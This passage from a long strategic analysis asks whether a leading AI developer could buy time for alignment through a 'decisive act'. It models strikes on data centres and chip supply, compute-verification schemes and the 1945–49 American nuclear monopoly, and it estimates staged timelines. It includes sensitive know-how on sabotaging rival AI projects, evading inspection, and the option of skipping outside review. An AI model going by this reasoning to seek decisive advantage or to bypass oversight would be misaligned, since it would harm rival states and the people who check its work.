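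MIRI's researchers expect a longer wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also says the necessary research could take decades. Yudkowsky hopes to make people more intelligent, which would take at least a generation if it meant altering embryos, because the children would have to grow up before they could help.

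The main disagreement is over whether people can trust AI to do most of this research. If they can, a few years might be enough. Otherwise, progress depends on human researchers, who have worked on the problem for more than 20 years without solving it.

### A model of strikes on computing hardware

A quantitative model from July 2026 estimates how long physical attacks on AI hardware would delay a rival's development. It was built to test whether states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage, but the results apply equally to a leader acting against its rivals.

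The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" a rival needs to train a system at a chosen level of capability, such as superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra hardware. If a new method lets a developer train the same model with half the processing, the developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

The paper then forecasts how much hardware the United States and China will have, using a projection of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing computing clusters. The forecast assumes that the United States restricts legal imports, smuggling and remote access, and China's share of the world total falls from about 14% to 9%. Because researchers need chips to run experiments, the paper uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how quickly algorithms improve with a given amount of hardware. Finally, it removes whatever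 a strike would destroy, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the rival reaches its target.

| Strike | What it destroys | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little |
| Minimal, chip supply | Most production of advanced chips | Almost ten times as much at its peak, but little if the rival already has the chips it needs |
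| Medium | Existing compute and chip supply together | Not much more at its peak, but strikes stay effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | Much more than any single strike |

None of these strikes gained more than three years when launched in the last year before superintelligence. Across all the cases, the author suggests treating a strike as a delay of roughly one to five years.

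Attacks on the chip supply work best while a rival still needs many more chips, but at that stage there is little evidence that its project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is good, the rival may already have most of the hardware it needs, in which case the leader would have to attack several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

The rival can also make better use of the compute that survives. AI companies compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, a government could give its leading company 90% of the remaining compute, and 90% of any built later, to use only for AI research. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After a lighter attack, the leading company might end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

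These results depend on several assumptions, most of which make the estimated delay too short if they are wrong.

| Assumption | If it is wrong, the estimated delay is |
|---|---|
| The rival pays whatever it costs to keep building as planned | Too short, because frightened investors and insurers would withdraw |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Too short, because algorithms would improve more slowly |
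| Better algorithms help equally at every scale | Too short, because some would be little use without a lot of hardware |
| The rival loses only hardware | Too short, because replacing lost data or staff takes time too |
| The chip factories' own suppliers survive | Too short, because new factories would have to wait for equipment |
| The strike destroys as much as the attacker intends | Too long, because more of the rival's hardware would survive |

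The assumption about faster research probably matters most, and the author says the three-year limit depends on it. But a leader would consider a decisive act mainly against a determined rival that was close to building dangerous AI. For such a rival, the assumptions about spending and research are reasonable, so the short estimates are the right ones to plan with.

The delay might also be hard to use well. The rival would probably move its projects into hardened military sites and focus on AI that could defeat its attacker. Both sides could then spend the extra two years preparing for another attack, which would leave less time and fewer people for alignment.

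### Why destroyed hardware comes back so quickly

A strike on data centres gains little because chip factories keep delivering more hardware every year. Suppose that a rival's stock of compute doubles every T months and that a strike destroys a share s of it, but new chips arrive as planned. If the dangerous system needs K times the stock the rival had before the strike, the delay is

T × log₂(1 + s/K).

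Without the strike, the rival would have reached K times its old stock after T × log₂(K) months. The strike leaves it short by s, so it reaches that level only when it would have had K + s under the original plan, after T × log₂(K + s) months. The delay is the difference between the two times.

For a stock that doubles every 12 months and a strike that destroys 90% of it, the formula gives:

| Compute the rival needs | Delay |
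|---|---|
| As much as it had before the strike | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months |
| Four times as much | 3.5 months |
| Ten times as much | 1.5 months |

The rival recovers its old stock within a year, because it was about to double that stock anyway. If it needed ten times as much compute, the loss would be small compared with what it still planned to build. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the compute needed to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. The total stock need not grow as fast, but if it did, every delay in the table would be half as long.

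Stopping chip production for F months adds F months to the delay if the rival still needs more chips than it has left. A chip factory takes 20 months to build in Taiwan, so losing the factories would raise the delay in the top row from 11 months to 31. Destroying only the factories gains the leader 20 months if the rival needs more chips than it has, and otherwise gains nothing.

Better algorithms shorten all of these delays. If they cut the compute needed for a given system to a third every year, the 31 months fall to about 21. The true figure would be in between, because a rival left with a tenth of its chips would run fewer experiments and improve its algorithms more slowly. As a rough check, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress, and a rival that lost 90% of its chips would be at a tenfold disadvantage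 until it replaced them.

### What lasting enforcement needs

To prevent this recovery, somebody has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, notice when better algorithms make small projects dangerous, and stop anyone who cheats.

Tracking new chips would be the easiest part of enforcement. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Astral Codex Ten compares such rules with the American system for addictive medicines, in which manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. Finding the millions of chips already in use would be harder.

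The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit would be strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025 used about four times as many operations. Developers could keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish between running a model and training one.

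One way to tell training apart from answering users is to restrict communication between racks, the cabinets that hold the processors. Racks constantly exchange updates to the model during training, but mostly send text when answering users. For a model with a trillion parameters, one update might fill a terabyte, which would take more than a day to send at a limit of 10 megabytes a second. But developers are learning to train with much less communication, and by one rough estimate their methods could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold.

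Inspectors could also record the data going in and out and repeat some of the computations to check that a permitted program produced the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes choosing which computations to repeat at random, from records that the operator can't change later, and repeating them on isolated machines so that secrets don't leak. If inspectors check one computation in 1,000, an operator that runs 5,000 forbidden ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. Sampling can't detect computations on hardware that the inspectors don't know about.

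Algorithms are harder to control, because researchers can carry them in their heads. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then in ten years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one almost 60,000 times larger does today. The compute limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to stay equally strict, and would eventually cover ordinary university computers.

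Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. *AI 2040* instead has developers publish their research, so that no company gains much by paying for a discovery its competitors can copy. Some of its readers object that published discoveries would also reach hidden projects, and want to restrict publication, although that would make outside checks harder.

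Inspectors can only report what they find, so somebody must be willing to act on their reports. Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and visa bans, then disrupting a project directly if necessary. A leader that relied on force would need good intelligence to find new projects and would have to attack each one.

### How long verification takes to build

Governments could start with simple methods while engineers developed better ones. *AI 2040* relies on monitoring equipment that Astral Codex Ten says would take one to two years to have ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives estimates for individual methods:

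| Method | Time before use |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Less than 1 year |
| Permanent monitoring of data centre entrances | Less than 2 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that prove their location by answering signals | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, then 1 year to make and fit |
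| New chips with secure controls built in | At least 2 years, then more than 1 year to replace old chips |

These estimates date from November 2024, and engineers have worked on some of the methods since. Changes to a chip's software could be ready within a month or two, but redesigning the chip itself would still take more than two years. Other parts remain immature. In one early test, erasing a rack's memory in a way an inspector could verify took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

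AI could speed up much of the design work, but governments would still have to manufacture the equipment, install it and convince each other that it contained no backdoors. If the leader started this work only after its attack, the whole two-year delay could pass before the full system was running. The simple methods take less than a year, but they require the rival to let inspectors into its buildings.

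### Imposed and agreed enforcement

A rival that has agreed to inspections can inspect the leader's data centres in return, and no longer has to fear that the leader will race ahead. But a rival that has just been attacked gets neither benefit unless the leader offers them, and it has strong reasons to hide chips and expel inspectors.

Iraq shows how much force it can take to impose inspections. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons and equipment over more than seven years, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq was under severe sanctions during those years, and foreign aircraft patrolled much of the country. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so the leader could hardly impose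 similar terms on them unless its AI had first given it an overwhelming military advantage.

Agreements can fail too. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* therefore treats its agreement as temporary and plans for the important work to be finished within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses or a hidden project catches up.

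An agreement also has to include enough countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, one of those countries would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. The two powers would have to persuade or compel the rest of the world, so even an agreed halt might have to be imposed on some countries. Imposing it on countries with few chips would be much easier than imposing it on China.

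Barnett and Scher compare an international halt with two alternatives, an American project to take control of AI worldwide and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt and high under both alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt, medium under the standoff and high under the American project. These ratings are their own judgements, and both researchers favour a halt and assume that governments can agree to one and keep to it. The comparison is still relevant to a decisive act, which has much in common with the American project.

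Some readers of *AI 2040* would go further than inspection and dismantle the chip industry by agreement, including the machines that make the most advanced chips. One of them estimates that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave plenty of time to negotiate a new agreement if the first one broke down. The scenario's defenders reply that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous, because nobody else would have the hardware to stay ahead of it. The proposal would remove the washout problem almost entirely, but it would require governments to destroy an industry on which much of the world economy depends.

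Diplomats could prepare for an agreement before anyone is ready to sign one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. This work would also help a leader planning a decisive act, since it might need to offer its rivals inspections immediately afterwards.

### Could the leader run out of time without any rivals?

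Even a permanent halt to every rival project might gain little time, because the people in charge of the leader's AI could start competing with one another. In one thought experiment, a limited AI has removed all outside pressure and given a group of artificially enhanced people as long as they like to design its successor. The most recently enhanced members discover that the procedure has changed their values. The rest of the group can vote them out of the project if it finds out, so they try to launch an existing design at once, while they still have influence. They may also be the most persuasive people in the group.

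The same thing could happen among ordinary people. Suppose the AI will launch its successor only if two-thirds of voters agree, and a faction that now has two-thirds of the vote is slowly shrinking. That faction has a reason to vote for a launch this year, before its opponents can block it, even if another decade of checking would be wiser.

A hurried group risks overlooking a flaw in what it tells the AI to do. One well-known proposal would have an AI act on a compromise negotiated among everyone's wishes. For years, no one noticed that this would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, because everyone else would concede a lot to avoid being hurt.

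A critic replied that an act which fails to buy ample time is not a pivotal act. The scenario's author answered with Arbital's own example of the copied researchers, who might still fail despite their extra time. Even if the critic is right, the definition doesn't help a leader much, because nobody can know beforehand how long the winners will stay united.

A more practical reply is that the leader has only its own side to manage, and can settle the rules before it acts. It could divide control among several institutions and require broad agreement, or a long waiting period, before anyone builds a more powerful system. Such rules would help, but they would have to last as long as the safety work. Thirty years would include at least seven American presidential elections, and a president who feared what a successor might do with the AI would have a strong motive to use it first.

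If the leader's own side stays patient for I years, the time available for safety work is

min(R + D, I).

Ten years without rivals is worth only four if the winners launch a successor after four.

### Low, middle and high estimates

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that safety work still needs | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Delay from one strike on data centres | 1.5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
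| Delay from one strike on data centres and chip supply | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Delay from repeated strikes | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Delay from agreed inspections | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The low figure for safety work assumes that AI does most of the research honestly. The middle figure is the time *AI 2040* sets aside for its expert-level systems, and the high figure reflects the decades MIRI's researchers expect. The delays from a strike on data centres alone come from the washout example. The delays from repeated strikes, and from strikes that include the chip supply, follow the July 2026 model. The five-year figure applies only if the attacks begin well before the rival is close to superintelligence.

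For agreed inspections, the low figure is roughly how long the Iran deal lasted, and the high figure is roughly how long the American-Russian treaties lasted. The middle figure is a guess. A leader that uses force alone can meet the low requirement with repeated strikes, or with a single strike if everything goes well, but not the middle one. A cyber operation would probably gain about two months.

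## What does the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 show?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. It did not use that lead to stop the Soviet programme, and it probably could not have done so without a long war in Europe. It had too few bombs for most of the period. By one estimate from the time, it would have needed about 19 more months to make enough to defeat the Soviet Union.

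### How long Washington thought it had

American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, told the secretary of war that a technically advanced country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, thought it might take 20 years.

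Bush and Conant were nearly right, but intelligence analysts later moved away from their estimate. In October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date, although it acknowledged in a memorandum to the president, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that nobody could determine how far the Soviets had got. The CIA gave the same date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

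The analysts went wrong mainly because they judged the Soviet programme by its supply of uranium, which pre-war geological surveys suggested was poor. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviets could not have that much ore, but Soviet miners were already digging it out of the Urals.

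The estimates also failed to allow for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Lyncean Group. Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the American lead might have lasted 61 to 73 months. The Soviets also benefited from knowing for certain, after Hiroshima, that a bomb would work.

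### Too few bombs

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official number of American bombs. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an environmental group, gives higher figures.

| Year | Official count | NRDC count, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
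| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The two counts conflict less than they seem to. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the official figure for 1947 to the end of June in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*. If the later official figures are also from the middle of the year, the two columns show the size of the same growing stockpile six months apart.

Most of these bombs were unassembled sets of parts. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for seven, none of them assembled. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile that year, and that the armed forces lacked teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry the weapon, all based in New Mexico. When General Curtis LeMay ordered the bomber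 force to practise an attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, no crew completed the mission as planned.

Some of the delay was by choice. In August 1945 Groves's staff expected to make about three bombs a month, which would have given the United States roughly 70 by mid-1947. But the war ended, many of the scientists went home, and technical trouble threatened to close part of the reactor site that made the plutonium. Other delays were harder to avoid. Norris and colleagues describe shortages of explosive castings and of the devices that start the chain reaction. Acceptable castings arrived only in April 1947. A new core that got 75% more explosive power from the same material was first tested in spring 1948. The first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the monopoly ended.

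### What a strike would have achieved

In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of officers what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined TROJAN, the war plan then in force, which called for 133 bombs on 70 cities in about 30 days. The committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target.

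Even so, it expected Soviet industry to lose only 30% to 40% of its capacity, and not permanently. As many as 2.7 million people would die. The government would not surrender, and most of the population would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although it would later run short of fuel. The attack would help win a war only if other forces followed it up promptly.

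The planners also lacked information. Harmon and colleagues had little reliable evidence of the size or location of Soviet military stockpiles. Secrecy also kept the committee that forecast Soviet campaigns from knowing the timing or scale of the planned atomic attacks, so it could not allow for them.

TROJAN was a plan for fighting a war that the Soviet Union had started. The committee analysed the damage to oil, steel, chemicals, aircraft, machine tools, electricity and railways, but did not analyse the atomic programme separately. A strike meant only to stop that programme would have needed far fewer bombs. But the United States would have had to find every important site, when the CIA could not even say how far the work had got, and the strike might still have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe.

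The timetable below places the main events on the same scale. The dates for 133 and 400 bombs are interpolations between the two stockpile counts. According to American Diplomacy, planners thought 400 bombs were necessary to defeat the Soviet Union.

| Event | Months after the first American test |
|---|---|
| United States has 133 bombs, enough for TROJAN | about 44 |
| First Soviet test | 49 |
| United States has 400 bombs | about 68 |
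| CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb | 96 |

If the CIA's forecast had been right, the United States would have reached 400 bombs with 28 months to spare. A president who relied on it and ordered a build-up at this pace would have run out of time.

### Threats, war and the Baruch Plan

Some people proposed using the monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country had progressed far enough to be a threat.

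The most famous advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In October 1945 he argued that war would be justified, and a pretext easy to find, if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation after being given time to consider. Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* describes a 1948 speech in which he argued that, if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally worse to go to war after the Soviets had the bomb than before.

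Scholars still dispute what Russell was advocating. Perkins (1994) distinguishes the view that the West should attack immediately or soon from the view that it should attack unless the Soviet Union, under threat of war, accepted international control of atomic energy. He attributes the second view to Russell and thinks Russell did not expect it to lead to war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, describes Russell's position as a conditional threat. According to The Spectator (1996), when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

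Perkins's reading fits the article of 1945, in which war depends on a Soviet refusal. But that condition matters less if a refusal is likely, and in a letter of May 1948 Russell accepted that the Soviets might overrun Western Europe and still thought war worthwhile. Stalin also had reason to think an American threat was a bluff, since Fuchs had passed on figures for American production of bomb material. In June 1948, while the American monopoly still held, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but not the ones fitted to carry atomic bombs.

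The American government tried negotiation instead. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. The talks took up almost half the lead and ended without agreement in May 1948. Soviet scientists kept working on their bomb throughout.

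*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure. Boudreaux concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and expects rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. The plan's terms partly support Boudreaux's conclusion, because the Soviets would have had to open their territory to inspection while the Americans still had bombs.

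American leaders had several reasons not to go further. They had few bombs and no way to protect Western Europe, and the public wanted the troops home. They did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953, and the CIA repeatedly told them that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Many of them also thought it was wrong to start a war, and Truman said in a 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The bomb shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because by the end of 1951 the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviets had only a handful they could deliver, yet the United States still did not attack.

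### How far the comparison holds for AI

Production, decisions and secrecy all took time in the 1940s, as they would for a leader in AI. But the American lead was unusually long. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, and in three of them the gap was four months or less. Today's leads in AI are closer to those three gaps than to the American nuclear lead.

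Each month of lead might matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons, because advanced AI could speed up research on its successors, whereas a stock of bombs does not speed up the development of better ones. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that a leader only months ahead could then be many generations of technology ahead, enough to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely and keep its monopoly with far smaller losses than the United States would have suffered in the 1940s. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In Bostrom's example, a project with a six-month lead takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and gets there three months before its rival's AI begins to drive its own improvement.

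Faster production might have been enough in the 1940s. The United States had about 190 bombs at the time of the Soviet test, and it would have had 400 if it had made them slightly more than twice as fast. But much of the delay came from waiting for materials, new designs and test explosions, and AI might have shortened those waits less than it shortened the paperwork.

A leader that needed only software would avoid the kind of shortage Truman discovered in 1947, because software is easy to copy, but a leader that needed interceptors or robots would not. Easy copying also makes theft more damaging. Soviet spying shortened the American lead by only about a fifth to a third, because a country with the blueprint still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a trained model needs only suitable computers. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, after studying the leaks from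 the Manhattan Project, rejected the idea of leaving AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects the key ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

An AI leader would also face obstacles that the United States did not. It would have to align its AI, a problem the atomic bomb did not pose. Manhattan Project scientists did have to check that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but that took only some informal calculations. The Soviet Union also had no atomic bombs to retaliate with before 1949, whereas China and Russia have nuclear weapons now. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

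Bostrom thinks the United States had, or could have obtained, a decisive military advantage during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. The stockpile figures suggest that "could have obtained" is more accurate, at least until 1949. He attributes American restraint partly to the enormous death and suffering a nuclear war would have caused, and expects that a state able to disarm everyone without killing anybody would be much more tempted to act. That is plausible, but the American monopoly provides no evidence either way, because the United States never had that option.

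The leaders of the 1940s also had less to fear from waiting. A Soviet bomb would end their monopoly, but few of them thought it would kill everyone by accident, as some people expect a misaligned AI to do. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a president who shared that expectation would do. But it could be difficult to convince the president that a rival had made a breakthrough. American aircraft found radioactive dust from the Soviet test within a week, yet some senior officials still doubted that there had been a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that a rival's breakthrough in AI is unlikely to leave anything as easy to detect.

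## Does any plausible lead cover the total?

A plausible lead probably would not cover the total. On the middle estimates, a cyber operation or an attack with existing weapons would take about 14 months from the day the leader has the necessary AI, which is twice the American lead over China. An act that depended on newly built weapons would take more than three years. If everything went unusually well, the first two routes might take only three months, and the lead over China would then be long enough.

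### Adding up the stages

| Stage (months) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align and validate (A + V) | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Prepare a cyber operation (B) | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Position existing forces (B) | 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Build new missiles and interceptors (B) | 12 | 36 | 84 |
| Groundwork for the decision (D₁) | 0.2 | 5 | 17 |
| Final approval (D₂) | under 0.1 | 1 | 7 |
| Execute (E) | under 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

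Execution might take a day, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. The middle estimate for execution is a month, which the TROJAN plan allowed for bombing 70 Soviet cities. The high estimate is a guess that leaves time to find sites the first attacks missed. Getting into position might take a week for forces that are already close to their targets, but it took the coalition five months in the 1991 Gulf War. The middle estimate for positioning, two months, is also a guess.

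In the next table, the first number in each range applies if the leader prepares its means and does the groundwork for the decision while still aligning and validating its system. The second applies if each stage starts only after the previous one is finished.

| Route (total months) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 3 to 4 | 14 to 25 | 46 to 99 |
| Existing military force | 3 to 4 | 14 to 21 | 46 to 68 |
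| Newly built weapons | 12 to 15 | 38 to 55 | 94 to 147 |

When the stages overlap, software and existing force take equally long, because alignment and validation last at least as long as either kind of preparation. The critical path runs from alignment through validation and final approval to execution. For newly built weapons, it runs through manufacturing instead. A robot-run industry would take longer still, about 50 months on the middle estimate. Molecular nanotechnology, if it works, might take only six months in the best case, with three months to align the system and three for the system to design and build the machines.

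Every step can at least start before the AI capability arrives, except auditing the finished system, approving its use and carrying out the act. If a government ordered its missiles two years early, the middle total for that route would fall from 38 months to 14.

### Comparing the totals with measured leads

| Lead | Months | Covers the 3-month total? | Covers the 14-month total? |
|---|---|---|---|
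| Between OpenAI and Anthropic | 1 to 4 | Only near the top of the range | No |
| United States over China | 4 to 8, average 7 | Yes | No |
| United States over China, if China steals the model after two months | 2.5 | No | No |
| Longest American lead over China since 2023 | 14 | Yes | Just, with nothing to spare |

A company acting alone would need almost everything to go right, because its nearest rival is another American developer. If the government backed the company and restrained its domestic rivals, only the lead over China would matter.

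That lead depends partly on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also puts it at seven months and attributes it partly to export controls. It warns that letting more powerful chips into China could advance its domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

### Which stage matters most?

The next table shows what happens to the middle totals if the leader halves the time for one stage and leaves the others unchanged.

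| Stage halved | Software only | Existing force | Newly built weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 38 |
| Align and validate | 8 | 8 | 38 |
| Build or position means | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Decide | 13.5 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| Execute | 13.5 | 13.5 | 37.5 |

Alignment and validation is the only stage where a speedup alone brings any route close to the available lead. Halving it brings the total to eight months, which is one month longer than the average lead over China but equal to the US government's estimate. Whether the lead is long enough therefore depends on a one-month difference, which is well within the measurement error.

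Setting aside two months of a seven-month lead for approval and execution leaves five for everything else. That is just enough for the groundwork for the decision. Preparing a cyber operation takes six months, so the leader would have to start a month before the lead began. Alignment and validation would have to shrink from 12 months to five.

### What if research were ten times faster?

In the middle case, alignment and validation consist of four two-month rounds and a four-month final validation. Suppose each round splits its time as in the earlier example, with three-eighths for research, three-eighths for the training run and a quarter for people to judge the results.

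| Part of the middle total | Months now | Months with research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, coding and small experiments | 3 | 0.3 |
| Dealing with reviewers' objections | 1 | 0.1 |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 |
| People judging each round | 2 | 2 |
| Outside review | 3 | 3 |
| Final approval | 1 | 1 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10.4 |

If research is k times faster, the total is

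10 + 4/k

months. It can never fall below ten, however large k becomes. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

To get below ten months, the leader has to shorten the serial steps themselves. If better algorithms also made the training runs ten times faster, the total would fall to 7.7 months. Cancelling the outside review would save another three months, bringing the total to 4.7, comfortably within the lead over China. But it would also remove the only check by people who don't work for the leader.

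### The case that a short lead is enough

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that "mere months could be decisive", but only if a rapid intelligence explosion takes AI from roughly human level to far better than people within a few months. The leader might then need only the new systems, because superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of a country that lacks them. Without such an explosion, Aschenbrenner thinks in terms of one to three years.

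In Gan's model (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the same lead becomes more valuable as takeoff proceeds. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario. By Gan's formula, the developer reaches about 0.1 in the first six months and goes from 0.29 to 1 in the last six. A six-month lead is therefore worth about seven times as much capability at the end as at the beginning.

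The leader still has only six months to act, and Aschenbrenner would spend much of that on safety. He says the leader might have to slow down for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin. A leader seven months ahead that paused for six would have one month left for everything else.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied his comparison with the Industrial Revolution to a slow takeoff in which progress is spread over many projects. He thought the leader could keep a decisive lead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research.

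He later wrote "My original argument was wrong" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays about the same. If most progress comes from published discoveries, which help every project, the lead in time shrinks as research speeds up. Suppose a leader has secrets that its rival would need 12 months to rediscover. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster and the leader adds no new secrets, the rival needs only 1.2 months.

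Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He was wrong to think that a project could easily maintain such a lead for several years. He thinks a single company might still manage it if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began.

His correction is a bigger problem for a decisive act than for his original question. If research speeds up for everybody, the lead needed to win a contest may shrink along with the developer's lead, so the developer's chances might not change much. But the serial steps in a decisive act would still take just as long. Research that is ten times faster cuts the middle total only from 14 months to 10.4, while it could cut a seven-month lead to three weeks.

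Secret methods may not protect a lead for long. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach a given capability. But these efficiency advantages mostly help developers make smaller, cheaper models. To keep a lead at the frontier, a developer probably also needs rapidly growing computing power.

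### Could a leader that stops have longer than it thinks?

A rival that borrows many of the leader's ideas will slow down if the leader stops advancing to align its system. Gan models this by assuming that the rival's own research proceeds at a steady rate while borrowed ideas close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Let u be the ratio of borrowed progress to the rival's own when the leader stops. If the rival had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

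(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

If the rival borrows four-fifths of its progress, u is 4 and the lead doubles. If it borrows nothing, the lead stays the same. Gan's full model also lets computing power grow and AI speed up research. It gives these results for a rival that starts six months behind:

| Share of the rival's progress that it borrows at first | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
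| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |
| None, and the rival has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

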